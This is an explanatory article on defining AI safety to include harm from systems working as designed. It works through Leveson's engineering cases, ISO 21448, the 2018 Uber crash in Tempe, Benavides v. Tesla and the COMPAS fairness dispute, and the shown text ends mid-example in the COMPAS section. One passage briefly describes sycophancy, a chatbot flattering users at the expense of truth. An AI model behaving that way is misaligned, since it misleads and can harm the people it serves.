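# Defining AI safety to cover both harm from systems working as designed and harm from systems that fail

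## What counts as a failure, and what the wide definition adds

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. People in the field have never fully agreed on its scope. The UK government noted in 2023, while preparing the first AI Safety Summit, that the term had no universally agreed definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), who favour a broad definition, still found no consensus.

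One disagreement is over whether AI safety includes harm from systems that work as designed. Hardly anyone would dispute that a warehouse robot that misreads a sensor and hits a worker is a safety problem, but opinions divide over a face-recognition camera that correctly identifies a peaceful protester and so leads the police to them. The camera made no error, but a person was still harmed through its use.

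The *wide definition* of AI safety covers harm from AI systems whether they failed or operated correctly. Khlaaf (2023) gave perhaps its clearest statement in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, where she wrote that safety engineers have to deal with harm that comes from the intent behind a system as well as harm from failed attempts to carry out that intent. She criticized AI developers for treating "safe" and "does what we meant it to do" as the same property. In her example, a self-driving car needs to get into the right lane before a turn, and it can fully meet that requirement by cutting in front of someone. The engineers therefore need a separate safety rule, which in her version forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second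 squared.

Narrower definitions tend to depend on the word "unintended". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes AI safety as research into the causes of unintended behaviour in machine learning systems, which are programs that learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. CSET explicitly leaves out how an organisation fits such a system into its existing networks and trains the operators. An influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues used wording similar to CSET's. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) bases its account on whether a system operates "as it ought to", and adds another common definition, the prevention of unintentional harm to life or critical systems.

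These formulas cover different cases. Unintended *behaviour* is the machine doing something its makers did not want, but unintended *harm* can also follow from behaviour they did want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "accidental" for harm that nobody wanted, and points out that a system can carry out its task effectively while producing consequences its designers were trying to avoid. The wide definition therefore adds a great deal to a definition built on unintended behaviour, but less to one built on unintended harm, which leaves out only the harm that somebody meant to cause.

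### Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

All of this depends on what "safety" means, and engineers have had a working definition for decades. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) applies it to AI, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The first six words are identical to the definition of safety in ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft standards for everything from machinery to toys.

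A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be; Habli treats it as the product of the two. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is a language model that writes text biased against some groups. She rates the severity as critical because the text could incite violence or lead to discrimination against many people. She rates the likelihood as occasional, which in her scheme means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

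No engineer can measure whether a risk is "unacceptable". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the later edition of the same guide, ties acceptability to the current values of society and warns against reading "safe" as a promise of no danger. Habli goes further, treating acceptability as a social question in which the people exposed to a risk, or representatives they trust, should have a say.

None of these definitions mentions anything breaking, so a sharp kitchen knife in perfect condition is a hazard. Under the 2014 guide, designers consider both a product's *intended use*, which is use in line with the supplier's information, and its *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use the supplier did not intend but could readily have predicted from how people behave. By the engineers' own account of safety, the wide definition is fairly ordinary, and definitions that require an error or a malfunction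 depart from older practice.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Whether a system failed is a separate question, and the answer depends on its *specification*, the stated or implied account of what it is supposed to do. A *failure* is a departure from the specification through a fault, an error or a loss of performance. *Correct operation* means that the system met its specification with no fault, which is what people usually mean by "working as designed".

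Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent much of her career distinguishing failure from harm. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she defines *reliability* as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. By *safety* she means that no accidents happen, and she counts an event as an accident if it causes a loss that nobody planned and that people find unacceptable. Leveson thinks accidents can happen even when no component fails, contrary to what many engineers assume, and her best-known example is a spacecraft.

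NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 and lost it as it arrived at Mars. The cause is not certain, but Leveson describes the most likely sequence in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. Each of the three landing legs carried a sensor to detect touchdown, and the software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. Engineers knew about the false signal, but the software requirements did not describe it, so the programmers did not allow for it. At an altitude of 40 metres, the software began reading the sensor data, treated the stored false signal as a landing and shut the engines down. The lander fell, hitting the ground at 22 metres per second. The legs had behaved normally, and the software had responded to the signal as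 its requirements specified.

However, Leveson also reports that the flight software was required to protect against a premature touchdown signal. The software met its detailed requirements but failed this broader one, which suggests that the question of whether it failed may have no single answer.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a clearer example. Its main and backup guidance computers received a value that their software could not handle, and both shut down, as their designers had planned. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, where switching to a spare makes sense, but here the spare was useless because it ran the same software.

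A system can also be safe without being reliable. A railway signal that turns red whenever its electronics malfunction may delay trains often without hurting anyone. Engineers call such a system fail-safe. Leveson gives the further example of human operators who prevent accidents by ignoring a procedure that is dangerous in the circumstances. Sometimes reliability and safety conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

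Accidents often happen without a failure, according to Leveson, whose view Dobbe (2022) passes on to AI researchers in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. She holds that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years trace back to flawed requirements, with coding errors playing little part. This is an expert's judgement, not a tally, and her five spacecraft cases only partly support it. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because ground software used English units instead of metric ones, and a Milstar satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer entered a wrong constant. Both look like plain mistakes. Still, the lander and the rocket show that checking every component against its requirements can miss the danger altogether.

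The car industry has a separate standard for this sort of danger, ISO 21448. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) describes it as dealing with unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, limits of performance or foreseeable misuse, "even without system failure". A *functional insufficiency*, in the broad sense, is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that causes danger even though no part has broken. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody thinks the brakes failed, because they did all that brakes can do, even though that wasn't enough to prevent the crash.

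### Four readings of "as designed"

Leveson's scheme works well as long as somebody has written the requirements down. She notes that without requirements, stated or assumed, there can be no failure, since any behaviour is acceptable. This makes the scheme hard to apply to machine learning, where developers typically supply examples and a score to improve and let the program work out the rest, so nobody writes a full list of what the finished model should do. The brief on specification in CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series compares the difficulty to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. Habli calls it *under-specificity*, the gap between what people want from an AI system and the concrete specifications that developers use to build it. He thinks it is worse for general-purpose models, because their developers often avoid committing to a purpose or a setting at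 all.

"As designed" can refer to the written specification, what the developers intended, the objective they trained the model on, or what users expect. The same event can count as a failure under one of these meanings but not under another.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a bedside camera that warns nurses when a patient is about to get up and fall. The contract requires the system to catch at least 90 of every 100 falls in an acceptance test, and it catches 93. The company trained the model to minimize a score that adds 1 point for each false alarm and 100 points for each missed fall, and training brought the total as low as it would go. One night an elderly man who uses a walking frame sits up very slowly, the system gives no warning, and he falls and breaks his hip.

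Going by the **written specification**, nothing failed. The contract tolerates up to ten misses in a hundred, and this was one of them.

Judged by the **training objective**, nothing failed either, and silence was the better answer. Suppose the training recordings contained 1,000 slow movements like his, 4 of them ended in a fall, and the model cannot distinguish those 4 from the other 996. Sounding the alarm every time would add 996 penalty points to the score, while staying silent every time would add 4 × 100 = 400. A model that minimises the score will therefore learn to ignore people who get up slowly. If the engineers had set the penalty for a missed fall at 250 points, silence would have added 1,000, and the same training would have produced a model that sounds the alarm. Somebody chose the objective, quite possibly without thinking about walking frames.

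Judged by the **developers' intention**, the system did fail, at least if they wanted fewer broken hips. But intentions are unreliable evidence. After the accident, the developers may say, sincerely, that they wanted a cheap aid that catches most falls, and by that standard the system worked.

For the users, it failed badly. The nurses took silence to mean everybody was lying down, and they had cut their night rounds from every hour to every three hours. Few people read test results, but a nurse who had studied them would have expected about seven misses in a hundred.

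If the hospital then adds a line to the contract requiring warnings for patients with walking frames, the next identical fall is a failure by the written specification, even though the model hasn't changed. The company can respond by adding a sentence to the manual advising against use with such patients, which makes the same fall look like improper use by the hospital. The wide definition counts the broken hip in all of these cases, so people can go straight to asking whether the risk was acceptable and who could have reduced it.

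The same shift happens in published work. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classes misalignment, where a system's goals and behaviour deviate from what humans intended, as a type of malfunction. By that standard, a model that faithfully pursues its training objective has malfunctioned if the objective poorly matched what its makers wanted. Leveson would record no failure, because the model met its requirement. The *Playbook* also treats malfunction as a necessary condition for humans losing control of an AI system. If every departure from human intention is a malfunction, that claim is close to true by definition, and it mainly excludes the case where people hand over control on purpose and the system does as they asked.

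Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, use two different standards for failure. They start with Leveson's earlier definition, the inability of a system to perform its expected function. Among their examples they then list the software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre on Chinese social media. The software has exactly its intended effect, as they concede, so it is a success under Leveson's definition. They call it a failure because many western observers would consider the consequences socially harmful. It is an example of *harm by design*, harm that the developer built the system to cause, and they could include it in a list of failures only by calling it a failure.

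### Cause, kind and severity

Anyone who defines AI safety has to decide which causes of harm count, which kinds of harm count, and how severe the harm must be. The wide definition settles only the first question. People who accept it can still disagree about whether hurt feelings or a weakened democracy are safety problems, and about whether a harm has to reach some minimum size. Much of the dispute over the wide definition is about the kind and severity of harm.

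People who agree that harm can be a safety problem without a failure may still disagree about whether intended harm counts. Leveson defines an accident as an *unplanned* loss, which seems to leave out harm by design. But she also calls a chemical plant unsafe if it makes its chemicals reliably while continually releasing toxins, and a continual release is hard to describe as unplanned. Habli reports that system safety treats unintended harm as an accident or incident, and intended, malicious harm as a security event. For Khlaaf, safety protects the surroundings from the system, and security protects the system from its surroundings. The face-recognition camera described at the beginning, if used by a government that means to hurt protesters, would be a safety problem under Khlaaf's distinction and a security event under the one Habli reports. The UK government's 2023 wording includes harms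 that are "deliberate or accidental", so it would cover the camera under either distinction.

Sorting harms by cause is also hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks from general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two are causes, but "systemic" is partly a matter of scale, since it refers to what happens when a technology spreads through a whole society. Judged by the written contract, the case of the man with the broken hip has no obvious place in this scheme. Nobody misused the camera, it met its specification, the company expected some misses, and one fall is not a society-wide effect. The report does warn that its categories are not exhaustive. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, records these matters separately. Coders note in one field where the harm first arose, and in another whether it came from intended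 use or misuse. They are to base the second judgment on the use that led to the harm and "not on whether the system worked".

Most of the people arguing over which kinds of harm to include already accept that a system can do harm without failing. In the 1990 guide, harm meant physical injury or damage to health or property. Habli and McDermid, in *AI Safety*, similarly describe traditional safety management as preventing accidental harm that is typically physical. Habli's definition of safety is almost word for word the same as the 1990 one, but he now wants it to cover discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions as well.

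In *Risk of What?* (2025), Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, including Habli, propose widening the definition to cover psychological harm but not *systemic harm*, meaning broad harm to groups, institutions or society. Their main reason is practical. Systemic harm develops slowly, and politics, culture and economics all shape it, so existing risk assessment methods can't deal with it adequately. They also quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

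Neither objection applies to the wide definition, which Fearnley and colleagues themselves rely on. One of their examples is Dora, a voice assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients of Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the simple cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner. Researchers raised this harm as a possibility and did not measure it, but it would come from Dora doing its job well.

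Some researchers restrict safety to catastrophes, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that this can exclude a lot of harm from misalignment. *Sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, could amplify bias or cause psychological harm, yet some definitions omit such harms so that the analysis can concentrate on specific hazards. Habli's definition also has a threshold, but it applies to risk rather than severity. Because risk includes likelihood, a modest harm that reaches millions of people can be unacceptable while a terrible but remote one is acceptable. Fearnley and colleagues use this to answer the worry that their definition is too broad. They count even frustration and sadness as psychological harm, but a system that sometimes frustrates people can still be safe if people accept the risk.

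The three choices can be combined in any way. A researcher can hold the wide definition and care only about mass death, since a model that gives a paying customer accurate instructions for a biological weapon need not have malfunctioned. Another can count only malfunctions but include minor ones. Even careful writers lose track of this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, with no condition about cause. They then offer CSET's definition and that of Amodei and colleagues as evidence that researchers already hold something like this view, but both of those definitions contain the word "unintended", which restricts the cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are mainly arguing against a restriction to catastrophic harm, and they don't mention the restriction on cause.

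## A fatal crash with no recorded fault: the Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber, the ride-hailing company, had added its own automated driving system. That system was driving, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* (2018). The report said that every part of Uber's system had been "operating normally" when the car hit her, and that the system's data showed no faults or diagnostic messages. A definition of AI safety limited to malfunctions would exclude this death unless something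 in it were counted as a malfunction.

In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB wrote only that the driving system had not reported any sensor or system failures during the trip, and that investigators had found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. This is a weaker claim than the agency's earlier "operating normally", because a system can log only the failures its designers thought to check for. Nothing in this system's log marked the moment when it mistook a woman for a vehicle.

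### The last six seconds

Uber's software sorted each object the car's sensors detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a car or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still predict a crossing from the person's movements if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions and started again.

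NTSB investigators reconstructed this sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Along the next lane, or standing still |
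| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

For more than four seconds, the software tracked an object moving steadily across the road but never predicted that it would keep crossing. Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown this movement.

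With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software used the second to check the hazard and look for another path. The operator was supposed to use it to take over, but nothing alerted her that it had begun.

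After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car reached Herzberg. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

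Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash, although the delay looks like the worst of these choices. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so deceleration needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits from the start of the emergency would have slowed the car by about 10 mph, rather than the actual 4 mph. The earlier mistake in predicting her path mattered more. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before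 the original moment of impact and stopped in time.

The Volvo had also left the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain got similar results on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should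 take priority, changes the engineers could have made earlier.

### What the early accounts got wrong

Much of what people first read about the crash came from the preliminary report, and the NTSB later corrected several parts of it.

The operator had told investigators that she was watching the driving system's screen and that neither of her phones was in use. Freethink's *Emergency braking was disabled during self-driving Uber fatality* saw no particular reason to doubt her. But records from a streaming service showed that her account there had played a television show throughout the trip. The tablet that displayed the system's messages showed no requests for her to act in the minutes before the crash, and she did not touch it. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked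 up about 1 second before it.

Investigators had also written at first that the system was not designed to alert the operator, and KJZZ (2018), a local radio station, repeated this. The system did give an alert, but too late to help. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's automatic braking was disabled. That was true of Volvo's system, but Uber's could brake in an emergency within the limits described above. Smart Cities Dive wrote in its summary of the final report that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers. This is close to the NTSB's wording, but it leaves out that the software erased Herzberg's earlier positions. If the software had kept them, it might have predicted the crossing anyway. The article also lists "pedestrian" among the classes that the software gave Herzberg, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

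The preliminary report described that part of the road as not directly lit. Investigators who went back at night found that the streetlights were bright enough for a driver to see someone crossing. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

### Sorting the causes

The NTSB named as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed several contributing factors, and in its findings it discussed other causes that it left out of the official statement of cause. The table groups them into categories that are not the agency's own.

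| Cause | Place in the NTSB's conclusions | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watching her phone | Probable cause | Human oversight |
| Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks | Contributing factor | Company decision |
| Uber's ineffective supervision of its operators | Contributing factor | Company decision |
| Too little done to stop operators' attention drifting | Contributing factor | Company decision |
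| Herzberg crossing away from a crosswalk, impaired by drugs | Contributing factor | Outside the system |
| Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing | Contributing factor | Outside the system |
| Software unable to classify her or predict her path | Finding | Functional insufficiency |
| No hard braking when a crash was unavoidable | Finding | Functional insufficiency, chosen by Uber |
| Volvo's braking switched off without a full replacement | Finding | Company decision |
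| Second operator removed | Finding | Company decision |
| Mechanical condition of the car | Ruled out | Failure |

Investigators ruled out the only failure listed in the table. Although the probable cause was a human lapse, the NTSB's analysis makes it hard to justify treating the crash as human error alone and excluding it from AI safety. The agency attributed the operator's distraction to *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works, and noted that research consistently finds humans very poor at this kind of monitoring. The problem gets worse as the automation improves. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

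Uber also had reason to expect it. Supervisors rarely looked at the in-car video, but the checks made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. In autumn 2017, the company went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. If competition between companies encouraged that choice, it was also an example of *structural risk*, which arises from incentives and surroundings rather than a single failure or wrongdoer. Lina Karam, an engineering professor, told KJZZ that Uber wanted operators to pay attention to the road while also monitoring data, which takes attention away from the road. The data screen did not distract the operator that night, but the NTSB agreed that working alone had made the job harder.

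The system detected a woman for 5.6 seconds without ever recognising her. It failed to do what its developers intended, even though its log recorded no fault. But it mostly did what Uber had specified in the design, including the delay and the late alert. Car engineers have a way of handling such cases without deciding whether the system failed.

### Two standards for two kinds of cause

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the causes of harm between two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, and defines *functional safety* as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Such faults include a brake controller losing power and a bug that makes software depart from its requirements. The standard is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended.

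ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. ISO (2022) defines its subject, the *safety of the intended functionality*, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies of the intended function or its implementation. The standard calls a gap in what the developers asked for an *insufficiency of specification*, and a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor, a *performance insufficiency*. Either can have no effect until a *triggering condition*, a particular circumstance on the road, causes the dangerous behaviour.

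Both forms appear in the Tempe crash. The rule that erased past positions and the missing goal for people who cross away from crosswalks were insufficiencies of specification. The misclassifications are harder to place because the NTSB gives two explanations for them. In one passage it blames a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers, and in another it blames the general difficulty of identifying objects, which would make them a performance insufficiency. ISO 21448 would have required the developers to deal with them in either case. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as a type of systematic fault, so the line between the two standards is partly a way to divide the work between them.

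The standard also covers the operator. Like the 2014 safety guide, it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes use meant to do harm. One of its examples is a driver who falls asleep while a driver assistance system is steering. Another is a crash that needs two insufficiencies at once, one that sends the car the wrong way and one that keeps a camera from detecting that the driver isn't paying attention. The Uber crash resembled this second example. The test car's camera only recorded the operator, and the company added real-time alerts after the crash.

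ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios into four groups, by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and reduce the risk by changing the design, restricting where the car may drive, or handing control to a person. They use simulations and long test drives to look for the unknown hazardous ones. They aim to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

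A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk seems to be a known hazardous scenario. Uber trained its operators for it with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, and called the crash "predictable and avoidable". Uber's answer to the hazard was to hand control to the operator. Under the standard, Uber would then have had to deal with the foreseeable chance that she wasn't looking.

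However, the grouping depends on how finely engineers describe a scenario. "Pedestrian crosses mid-block" was known, but "person pushing a bicycle crosses mid-block at night, and the software keeps reclassifying her and discarding her past positions" may not have been, even though Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. A company can make almost any accident look unforeseen by describing it in enough detail, so the method works only if developers define their scenarios broadly enough before anything goes wrong.

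ISO 21448 would not strictly have applied to Uber's car, because it covers vehicles in series production, not prototypes, and its preliminary edition appeared only in 2019. But it shows that car engineers already agree with the wide definition of safety, since they treat danger from a working system and danger from a broken one as equally their responsibility.

The engineers have widened the range of causes that safety covers, but only partly. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, and it leaves cyberattacks to another standard. It also covers a narrow range of harms, because it takes its basic vocabulary from ISO 26262, which defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. That definition leaves out discrimination and harm to privacy or democracy, so a self-driving taxi that filmed every passer-by and sent the footage to the police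 could satisfy both standards.

A later ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), covers both causes for machine learning. It addresses dangerous behaviour that comes from random hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in a vehicle's AI components. Output insufficiencies are outputs that fall short without any fault behind them. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, so the details may change.

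### A jury divides the responsibility

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits. Courts do have to assign blame, and in *Benavides v. Tesla* a jury had to decide how to divide it between an inattentive driver and Tesla.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, a driver assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked SUV while Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

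In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the award at $42.6 million in compensation, divided between Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a *design defect*, a danger that every correctly made unit shares, even if no part was broken. Assigning percentages of responsibility also lets a court blame both the driver and the design, which is harder to do with the NTSB's single "probable cause".

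Tesla asked the trial court to set aside the verdict. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending. In July the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. Their main objection is that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

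Neither side's case depends on a malfunction. The plaintiffs argue that the car had defects and that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla replied in November that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Under ISO 21448, both explanations can be true, because the standard treats a driver's overconfidence in the system as a foreseeable hazard that the maker has to plan for.

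## A court risk score with unequal errors: COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that courts, jails and prisons in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it. Everyone agrees that Uber's car should have avoided Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but people agree much less on what COMPAS should have done.

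Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, describes how COMPAS works. The program turns answers to 137 questions about a person's criminal history, social surroundings, personality and attitudes into scores from 1 to 10 for several outcomes. Each score ranks the person against a reference population, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The program's developer has published the factors in each score but keeps their exact weights secret.

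The disputed score predicts *recidivism*, or reoffending, which Northpointe's guide for practitioners described as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that courts in Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

In Wisconsin, judges also saw COMPAS reports at sentencing. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to stealing a car, and later challenged his sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS scores. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists his three arguments: he couldn't test whether the score was valid because Northpointe would not reveal its code, the judge had relied on the record of people like him instead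 of treating him as an individual, and the tool took gender into account. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that the court let judges weigh a COMPAS report along with other factors, but not use it to determine how severe a sentence should be.

### ProPublica's count and Northpointe's reply

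ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had published its analysis of COMPAS two months earlier. Its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County for 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They could follow 7,214 of these people for two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending, ignored traffic tickets, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

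| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest who had scored medium or high. It was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest who had scored low, and it was much higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

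Northpointe based its reply on the *positive predictive value*, the share of people with a medium or high score who were later arrested again. It argued that a given score meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejects the finding of bias outright and accuses the reporters of using statistics that ignored the two groups' different rates of reoffending.

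Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, which inflates the false positive rate. The grouping does raise the rate, but it doesn't explain the gap between Black and white defendants. When the reporters counted only high scores, Black defendants were still about three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly given one.

One of ProPublica's arguments in its response to the company was weaker. It cited the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and which was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that higher-scoring white defendants were more likely to reoffend than higher-scoring Black defendants, but in its own table 59% of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black defendants. A higher score raised the odds more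 for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had assembled the two-year sample incorrectly, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high. The error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still holds.

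### Why the score could not satisfy both

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because they were measuring different things. The proof that the two measures conflict is nearly ten years older. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value, and p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that reoffends.

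The identity comes from counting. In a group of N people, N × p reoffend, and the score correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. A fraction PPV of all flags are correct and 1 − PPV are wrong, so multiplying the number of correct flags by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a score has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and 30% of group B reoffend.

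| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffend, missed | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

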